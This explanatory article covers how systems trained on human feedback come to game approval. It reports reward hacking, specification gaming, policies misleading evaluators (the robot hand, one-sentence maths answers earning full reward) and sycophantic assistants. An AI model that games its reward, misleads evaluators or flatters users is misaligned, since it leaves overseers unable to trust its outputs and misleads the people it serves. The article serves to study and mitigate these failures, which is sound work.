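# How AI systems trained on human approval come to game it, and what can be done

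## How does human approval become a training signal, and where can it go wrong?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use it for results that people can recognise as good but can't define with a rule, such as a helpful answer, a faithful summary or a backflip by a simulated robot. It has become a standard stage in training large language models, the text-generating systems behind chat assistants. Because the training rewards approval, it can also reinforce results that people approve of but that aren't good.

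An early case comes from 2017, when researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. In one task, a simulated robot was supposed to grasp a ball. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot instead placed its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. The human evaluators judged from the video, where the grasp looked right. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. In *Specification gaming* (2020), Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind used the hand to illustrate the behaviour in their title, in which an agent satisfies the letter of its objective but misses the outcome its designers intended.

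### From judgements to a reward

Reinforcement learning gives a numerical reward to each output of a policy (the model being trained, seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs or actions) and makes high-reward outputs more probable. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but a summary or a piece of advice has no built-in score, and people cannot rate every attempt. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran two million training episodes with at most 60,000 human labels. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) therefore uses a reward model, a second model that learns from the labels to predict how much people would approve of an output. The reward model then scores the attempts that no person looks at.

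*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built its InstructGPT models from GPT-3, which it had trained to continue text. OpenAI first trained GPT-3 to imitate contractors' demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts. For the reward model, contractors ranked between four and nine sample answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A single ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons.

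*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the paper on the OpenAI and DeepMind project, reports that people compared clips much more consistently than they scored them, which is why raters are asked for comparisons instead of marks out of ten. Comparisons are still noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

A single comparison also carries very little information. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from a public dataset in which a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, which was correct, longer and more cautious, but the label doesn't show which of these properties led to the preference.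 A reward model has to infer the reason from many other comparisons, and it can infer the wrong one.

To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

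When the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts that people will split evenly between them. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by reducing −log P(preferred answer over rejected answer) for each comparison. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference between two players' ratings to predict the odds of a win.

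The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change any prediction, and developers fix the zero point by convention. A high score means that people would probably choose this answer over the alternatives, not that the answer is true or that it helped the user.

In the last step the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. The reward at this stage has two terms:

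R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt and y the answer; π(y|x) is the probability that the policy now gives that answer, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this step began, and β is a weight the developers choose. The average of the log term over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence (Kullback-Leibler divergence), which measures how far the trained policy's outputs have moved from the starting policy's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which applied the same recipe to summaries of Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, adds the reason that matters most here, which is that a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward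 model's errors.

The penalty gives limited protection against errors in the reward model. The policy with the highest total reward multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and then rescales. For news summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, at which a one-point advantage in score would multiply the odds of one answer against another by e^10, or about 22,000. Real training runs stop well short of this optimum, but the formula shows that the penalty only limits how far the policy moves from the original model. A point earned through an error in the reward model raises an answer's probability as much as a point earned by being better. How quickly the errors come to dominate as optimisation continues is an empirical question, covered in the next section.

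Two popular methods drop the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) treats the policy's probabilities, relative to those of the starting policy, as implied scores and fits them directly to the comparisons. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) learns from single outputs that someone has marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. Both methods are simpler to run, but they still depend on people's judgement, and their implied scores can be wrong about new outputs just as a reward model's can.

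### Three quantities and the gaps between them

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three things that "the reward" in RLHF can mean. Most of the evidence on gaming can be organised around this distinction.

R* is the intended outcome, such as a correct answer or a program that works. Establishing it typically takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training at scale. R-human is the judgement an actual person gives, usually working alone and in a hurry. R-train is the reward used in training, in most cases a reward model's prediction of R-human.

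Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a table for Friday. R* depends on whether the restaurant holds a reservation for Friday. R-human is the thumbs-up that the user gives after reading "Your table is booked". R-train is the score that a reward model assigns to that reply. If we put the three on a common scale, the error in the training signal splits into two parts:

R-train − R* = (R-train − R-human) + (R-human − R*)

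The first bracket is the reward model's error in predicting people's approval. Some error is unavoidable because, as *Learning to summarize from human feedback* notes, a reward model has limited capacity and sees a small amount of data from a narrow range of outputs. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes a clear case from the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the agent later reached situations that nobody had rated, and the reward predictor sometimes overestimated their reward. One agent ended up hitting the ball back and forth indefinitely without winning or losing points. No evaluator had asked for this, and a few more comparisons would probably have stopped it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* concludes from the same behaviour that people should keep giving feedback while the policy trains.

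People can also approve of the wrong outcome. This happened when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise text. Their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but did not mention copying. The trained model became what the researchers called a "smart copier", copying whole sentences 98% of the time on news articles and 71% on Reddit posts. Labellers nonetheless preferred its output to human-written summaries in 84% of the news comparisons and 96% of the Reddit ones. They liked a baseline that simply copied the first three sentences of the text even better.

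The copied summaries were usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each type, they judged 29 of the copier's news summaries and 26 of its Reddit summaries accurate, against 19 and 8 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. That may be part of why labellers approved of copying. But it does not explain why they ranked copied text above summaries that people had written, and the researchers concluded that the labellers were not evaluating the quality that the policy was meant to learn. Checking for copying is quick, so a labeller who mainly does that can get through a lot of work.

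More data from the same labellers would not have helped, because it would have taught the reward model their shortcut more exactly. I think this is the main practical difference between the two brackets, and the Bradley-Terry formula tends to hide it by treating people's inconsistency as random scatter around an underlying score. The 2017 team even allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random. Random mistakes average out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns a shared shortcut as if it were a preference. Improving the labelling itself did help. The later summarisation project gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and they came to agree with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other.

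Errors of judgement can also pass from people into the reward model, which connects the two brackets. The policy never observes R-human directly, so tricks that work on the reward model will often fail on people, who can then reject the bad output. But Wen and colleagues point out that the reward model learned from people. If confident rhetoric sways human judges, they will favour it in their labels, the reward model will score it highly, and a policy that exploits the reward model will learn to use rhetoric that also works on the judges.

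So far this section has treated R-human as a fixed standard, but what a person approves of depends on who they are and what they can see. A system that acts in the world can affect both, so the remaining way to game approval is to change the people or what reaches them. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users. It could give good directions, or it could nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach, and the satisfaction scores would look the same. If it nudges them, the reward model may predict approval perfectly and the users may sincerely approve, but the system has produced that approval by changing the standard they judge it by.

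The robot hand is a mixed case. Krakovna and colleagues list it under inaccurate human feedback, which is fair, since the evaluators were mistaken about the grasp. But the hand's position determined what the camera showed them, and improving their view, rather than the evaluators themselves, fixed the problem. Evaluators often see only part of what a system did, and this matters enough to discuss separately later.

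### Gaming without intention

Reward hacking means raising a proxy reward (the score used in training in place of the intended outcome) through behaviour that does not serve that outcome. It is a special case of Goodhart's law, the principle that measures which track something well tend to stop tracking it once they become targets. In RLHF, the measure is human approval or a prediction of it.

A reward model's average accuracy on ordinary outputs is a poor guide to how well it will work under optimisation, mostly because optimisation searches for high-scoring answers. A reward model might score 99 of every 100 answers correctly and wildly overrate the other. A developer who checks it against human labels on a random sample will hardly notice the flaw and will judge the model excellent. But a search for the highest-scoring answer will find the overrated one almost every time.

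A system can learn all of this without wanting approval or having any notion of a judge. Ziegler and colleagues explain the copying this way. Their starting model sometimes copied, and it was accurate when it did. The labels favoured accuracy, so training reinforced copying. In a clearer example from the same project, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward while training still kept the policy close to natural language. Because labellers had been instructed to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, the model soon produced nothing else, even from innocent prompts. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and found out when training had finished.

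OpenAI wrote of agents adopting policies that "trick the evaluators". That accurately describes the effect on the evaluators, but it implies an intent to deceive that isn't needed to explain the behavior. If the hand happened to cover the ball in a few early clips, and evaluators preferred those clips, ordinary reinforcement could have taught the agent to keep doing it.

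## What happens when a policy is optimised hard against a reward model?

Optimising a policy against a reward model usually improves the policy's outputs at first and then makes them worse. The reward model's score keeps rising throughout, so a developer who watches only that score can't tell when the outputs start to get worse. Researchers call this decline overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured it, and most later work builds on those measurements.

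### A reward model in place of people

Finding the point where further optimisation starts to lower quality requires measuring quality precisely at many stages, and collecting enough human judgements would cost too much. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a reward model that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, which has 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They called it the gold model and treated its scores as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the better one.

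The team kept a tenth of these for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. These proxies approximate the gold model, as an ordinary reward model approximates human judgement. The team then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during training.

They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, and in most of these runs it did so without a KL penalty. The team used the KL divergence from the starting policy to measure how far each method had gone. For best-of-n it follows directly from the number of samples:

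KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is the natural one, which makes the unit the nat. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, and setting the starting policy's gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that two formulas fitted their curves:

Best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

The constant a determines the early gains, and b determines how strongly the errors reduce them. Their values differ for each method and each proxy. The team tried several formulas and kept those that fitted best, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot hold at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

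Suppose, as an invented example, that a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula. The gold score then peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4.

| Samples (n), approximate | KL in nats | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 24 million | 16 | 4 | 0 |

With these numbers, picking the best of six answers brings three quarters of the available gain. The gain falls back to that level at 22,000 answers and disappears at 24 million, where the chosen answer is no better than one drawn at random. The proxy score would keep rising throughout. In the experiments it rose roughly in proportion to d, so at d = 4 it would be about twice as high as at the point where the true score peaks.

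Under reinforcement learning, the same algebra puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1, and the gold score returns to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement, and also to do the same damage, so these results don't make it the safer method at a given KL. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. KL is a poor basis for comparing methods because a policy can drift in ways that affect neither score, while a small, targeted change can affect both a great deal.

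Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimisation (DPO) and similar methods. The gold measure was how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers.

### How much a bigger model or more data helps

As the proxy reward model grew, b fell smoothly, while a hardly changed under reinforcement learning, so a bigger reward model mainly delays and softens the decline. Policy size made less difference than the team expected, as they had thought a more capable policy might exploit the proxy sooner. With a policy of 6 billion parameters, the gold score peaked at nearly the same KL as with one of 1.2 billion, and the proxy and gold scores diverged by nearly the same amount. The larger policy gained less from optimisation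 because it started out better. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and neither policy was capable by current standards.

Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much new data improved results substantially, but training four times on the same data did not. The team could not find a simple formula for the effect of data.

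Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a scaling law in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, optimised against them using best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192, and recorded the peak gold score for each proxy. The peak gain grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

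If the quality of answers follows a bell curve, the best of n answers lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. For best-of-n sampling, log n is close to the KL divergence, which is why gains in the formula at first grow in proportion to d. The number of comparisons also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and, in the researchers' simplified model, carry no information about any others, so the labels can at most identify the best of those 2M. The smaller of KL and log M therefore caps the gain. Aouad and colleagues conclude that developers should let the permitted KL grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

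If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion comparisons. The experiments rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are less conclusive about the exact form. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), and slightly better once the researchers added noise to the labels. The researchers used no human labels and trained no policy, and they name both as the next things to test.

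### Why selection finds the errors

Even harmless-looking noise costs something under selection. Suppose a proxy score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error, with both following bell curves and neither depending on the other. An answer can reach the top of the ranking by being good or by being lucky, and the top answers are usually both. Gao and colleagues show that the real share of an answer's lead is

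variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

When quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores four points above average is, on average, two points better, and the other two points are error. A higher score still predicts a better answer, so independent noise of this kind makes optimisation less efficient but never makes answers worse on average.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, longer answers in the training data may tend to be better, so the reward model learns to reward length. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, past the point where extra length improves them. The reward model's error depends on which answers the policy produces, and optimisation pushes the policy towards answers where that error is large.

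Hard optimisation against a proxy can fail even when the proxy's errors don't favour bad answers on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives a small example in which quality follows a bell curve and the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right. Only middling answers receive random errors, and these average out to zero, so an audit for bias at each level of quality would find none. But the errors have a wider spread than quality does, so an extremely high score is far more likely to belong to a middling answer with a lucky error than to an excellent one. Selecting for ever higher scores therefore yields middling answers.

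In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, by contrast, optimising harder against the proxy raises the gold score to a ceiling and never lowers it. The proxy in their proof scores each answer at its expected quality given the comparisons, so an answer that nobody compared gets an average score. This suggests that much of the decline in real systems comes from high scores for answers about which the training data provide little evidence. The gold score would fall less if the reward model gave unfamiliar answers cautious scores, which is the aim of some remedies in a later section, such as ensembles of reward models.

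### When a KL penalty helps

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a stronger KL penalty worked like stopping training sooner. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. At a given KL distance, penalised runs reached higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty can keep a policy near the peak gold score but cannot raise that peak, and developers still need an independent measure of quality to find it.

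Kwa and colleagues asked whether limiting KL could at least guarantee that a flawed reward does no harm. They write the proxy reward as true quality plus error, and their answer depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

For example, suppose a starting policy's answers have an error above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy copies it in 999 of every 1,000 responses and gives an answer with an error above 1,000 in the remaining one, which raises the average proxy score by about 1. Such answers are a million times more likely than under the starting policy, which gives them once in a billion responses, but they are still so rare that the KL divergence is only about 0.013 nats. Larger, rarer errors can produce the same gain with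 even less divergence. With an error above a million once in every million responses, the KL divergence is about 0.00003 nats.

If the probability of an error larger than t falls exponentially, as e^−t, the same manoeuvre requires about 1 nat of KL divergence at either distance. The policy therefore can't reduce the divergence by seeking out rarer and larger errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove in general that, when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policy can reach any proxy score while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays arbitrarily close to zero. If true quality is light-tailed, this policy is no better than the starting policy, an outcome they call catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit.

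The first theorem proves that bad policies exist within any KL allowance, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues say that depends on how training proceeds. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One scored 30,000 random strings of text, and the other scored random strings and 16,000 strings generated by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly bell-shaped, though one for random strings was ambiguous. The researchers then used the second reward model's gradients to search for text with unusually high scores. The best string they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would increase the KL divergence by more than 13 nats and the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny fraction of possible texts, so a more extreme error may exist.

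Gao and colleagues measured a decline that the reassuring theorem might seem to rule out if reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that error and quality are not independent, which fits the example of overlong answers. Alternatively, they suggest, better searches would find heavy tails, or OpenAI's reward models had them and the open ones do not. They conclude more broadly that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

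### Proxies that are good enough near home

The surest protection would be a proxy that is safe under any amount of optimisation. Joar Skalse and colleagues studied this possibility in 2022. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected value while lowering the expected true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, summarise what they found: a proxy meets this condition only if it is the true reward up to scaling. (Trivial cases, such as a reward that is the same for everything, don't count.)

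The condition is so strict because a policy can give different answers with different probabilities. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 3, which ranks them correctly. A policy that always gives the middle answer gets 1 on both. A policy that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst answer 60% of the time has an expected proxy reward of 1.2 and true reward of 0.8. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so this proxy is hackable.

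A hackable proxy can be harmless when fully optimised, if the policy with the highest proxy reward always gives the best answer. The result of Skalse and colleagues concerns whether any change of policy could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. It doesn't estimate how large the harm would be or how likely training is to cause it, and it doesn't imply that imperfect rewards are useless. Every proxy in the experiments of Gao and colleagues was hackable by this standard, and optimising them moderately still helped.

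Laidlaw and colleagues offer a definition closer to practice. It requires only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before reinforcement learning. Reward hacking occurs when optimising this proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one of their cases, a few autonomous cars travel among human drivers in a traffic simulator. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short journeys when people drive normally. When trained to maximise average speed, the autonomous cars learned to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

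Human drivers almost never park on an on-ramp, so the correlation had never covered this behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes the point precise. If r is the correlation, and both improvements are in standard deviations under the base policy, then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and a χ² of 1, the true reward has improved by at least 0.5. If the policy moved further to get the same proxy improvement, so that χ² is 4, the bound is negative and no longer guarantees that the true reward improved. The researchers therefore subtract a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward in training.

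The advantage of χ² over KL is that it responds more strongly when a policy makes rare behaviour much likelier. KL averages the logarithm of how much likelier the new policy has made its outputs, while χ² averages the ratio itself. In the invented heavy-tailed case above, where the policy makes a one-in-a-billion answer a million times likelier, the KL divergence is 0.013 and the χ² divergence is about 1,000. The same change therefore incurs a very small KL penalty but a very large χ² penalty. However, the bound requires both rewards to have finite variance under the base policy, and the heaviest-tailed errors do not.

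Laidlaw and colleagues also change the penalty to compare how often two policies end up in each situation, rather than the choices they make there. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, a proxy that counted the cost of insulin led to a policy that gave slightly less of it each time. Each choice looked much like the base policy's, but the patients' glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Policies trained with the conventional KL penalty never beat the base policy there, even at the penalty's best setting, whereas the new penalty cut the shortfall in true reward by about a third. The two comparisons are equivalent for a chatbot that gives a single reply, but not for systems that act over many steps, where small differences can accumulate.

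The evidence for chatbots is weaker. In the language-model experiment, the true reward was 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 after optimisation without a penalty. It was 16.81 with the KL penalty and 16.94 with χ². Either penalty prevented the collapse, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation among the KL runs. The comparison also uses the strength of each penalty that gave the highest true reward, and a developer would not have the true reward to guide that choice. However, Laidlaw and colleagues found that χ² worked over a wider range of strengths, which may matter more in practice than the best case.

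### What a gold model cannot show

In this language-model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, used a larger reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. In their other settings, they also trained a policy on the true reward to see the best possible result. They didn't do this for the language model because they found that a policy optimised hard enough could hack the "true" reward as well.

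A gold model doesn't tire, skim long answers or accept a claim because checking it would take an hour, so a policy can't exploit these human weaknesses. The gold model learned from people's labels and may have picked up some of their tastes, but the experiment treats those tastes as correct. If a policy learns to sound confident and the gold score rises, the experiment records an improvement. In the previous section's terms, the gold score stands in for both human approval and the intended outcome, so the experiment assumes there is no gap between them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work, and give the example of the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. They add that reward models may share errors with one another. A policy that exploits an error common to the proxy and the gold model raises both scores, so the curves don't reveal the problem.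 Both limitations would tend to make overoptimisation look milder than it is.

Mathematics allows a stricter test because answers can be checked against a key. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole. They trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. They ran the experiment with two such reward models, one from the Skywork family and one from the Qwen family.

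With the Skywork reward model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, out of a maximum of 1, while accuracy never exceeded 3 to 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first hundred training steps and accuracy fell to zero. A nearly perfect score can therefore come with almost no correct answers. The problems were very hard for so small a policy, which had few correct solutions to build on, so a stronger one might still improve with such rewards. Because these reward models estimate whether reasoning is sound rather than whether people approve of it, the result is evidence about learned rewards in general more than about human approval.

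The Qwen reward model looks for the first mistake in a solution, and the researchers scored each solution by its weakest step. The policy learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no mistake, so it earned full marks. An earlier test had made the Qwen model look the more robust of the two reward models, but the test did not predict what would happen under reinforcement learning. In that test, Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. They raised the small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but could not raise the Qwen model's at all.

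The policy trained on the Skywork score wrote elaborate solutions instead. Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems reworded without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the policy before training, so about 43% of the gain came from the wording. Rewording ordinary solutions had barely changed the scores of a larger Skywork model, mostly by less than 0.1. A developer who tested for sensitivity to style only on ordinary text could therefore easily have concluded that there was none to exploit.

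## Which features do reward models and people reward too much?

The experiment by Tiwari and colleagues showed that rewording a solution without changing its mathematics can lower a reward model's score. Reward models for ordinary conversation also respond to surface features, and they can reward such a feature too much for two reasons. The reward model may overrate something that people don't care for, such as padding. Or people may favour something that doesn't serve them, such as an assistant that agrees with their mistakes, and the reward model may learn that preference accurately.

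### Features that reward models overrate

The standard example is length, a spurious feature, which means it correlates with good answers but doesn't make them good. *A Long Way to Go*, by Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, drew attention to the link between response length and people's choices in the data used to train reward models.

Ordinary preference data can't show whether people wanted the extra words or what those words contained. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by rewriting answers. For each of five features, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each so that it exaggerated the feature, for example by making it longer and changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. Because both versions are rewrites, GPT-4o's rewriting habits should affect both. Four open reward models scored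 each pair, and three people judged it by majority vote.

The reward models chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, and people chose it in 33.7%. The reward models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. One such version, of an answer about exercise, replaced "healthy blood pressure" with "hemodynamic homeostasis". The reward models slightly favoured plain language, but people favoured it much more strongly.

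The reward models also chose vague answers, which touch on many topics and explain none, about 61% of the time, much more often than people did. Most of these questions required expertise in language processing research, so Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the pairs themselves. They knew what the experiment was testing, so this comparison is less independent than the others.

The reward models did worse on individual pairs than these averages suggest. On jargon and vagueness, they disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Always choosing the plainer answer would have matched people on 79% of the jargon pairs that had a clear winner.

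The training data suggest how this happened. All four reward models learned from the same collection of comparisons, and Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people chose that answer 54.4% of the time. They may have been choosing the technical knowledge that often comes with technical vocabulary in ordinary answers. The researchers add that people notice a feature more easily when nothing else differs between two answers. Either way, the reward models learned to favor jargon in comparisons where it was the only difference and people did not favor it.

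The reward models' strongest preference by far was for list formatting, but people shared it. The reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose it about as often. In the training data, too, when only one answer had a list, people had picked that answer 65.5% of the time, so the reward models had learned a preference that people have. The experiment didn't measure whether lists help people understand or use an answer, so it doesn't show whether people overvalue them.

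These biases matter more when a policy is trained to maximize a reward that has them. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained two chat models with four standard reinforcement learning algorithms, as baselines for their own method. The smaller model's answers became 31 to 47% longer, depending on the algorithm, and the larger model's 15 to 21% longer.

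Some of the apparent improvement came with that length. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, one algorithm raised the smaller model's win rate from 15.8% to 26.4%. With the benchmark's correction for length, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 21.4%, a little over half as much. The extra length may sometimes have been useful, so the correction could also remove some real improvement.

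Huang and colleagues also describe a run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies. The policy learned to keep apologising to raise its reward, until the training collapsed. The researchers don't report how often the policy apologised or what in the training data had made apologies score so well, so the case is more an illustration than a measurement.

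### The goblin episode

Developers can test for length and jargon because they know to look for them, but OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit nobody had thought to test for. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though the increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

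The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". Its instructions were to be playful and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent with the personality as without it.

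The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward, which OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the outputs with those words higher. OpenAI doesn't say how much higher, but even a small advantage can add up over training if it is consistent.

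The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. But as creature words became more frequent with those instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion without them. OpenAI concludes that the habit had transferred from one setting to the other. It also describes a second route, through the reuse of outputs. Developers often take a model's own answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them. Answers with goblins in them could therefore teach the next model to mention goblins, and that model's answers could enter the data in turn. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many goblins and gremlins, as well as a surplus of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

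OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 had. So OpenAI added an instruction for Codex that suppressed them.

OpenAI counted the goblins and audited the reward, but it inferred from those results how the habit spread. It doesn't report training a model without the reward to see whether the goblins would disappear. It also doesn't say whether the Nerdy reward came from people's ratings, a language model or a set of rules, so the episode is evidence about proxy rewards in general. The episode does show a weakness in judging answers one at a time, which is how people usually give feedback. OpenAI notes that a single goblin can be charming, and someone who sees only one answer has no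 reason to mark it down, because the problem appears only across many answers.

### Do people prefer to be agreed with?

Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task and examined whether it came from people's choices. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models chose convincingly written sycophantic answers over correct ones "a non-negligible fraction of the time". Optimising answers against a reward model sometimes made them less truthful and more sycophantic.

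In two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), one hypothetical and one with live conversations, participants rated a sycophantic model's responses 9% higher in quality on average than those of a non-sycophantic one. They also had more confidence in its ability and integrity. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic one was picked by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

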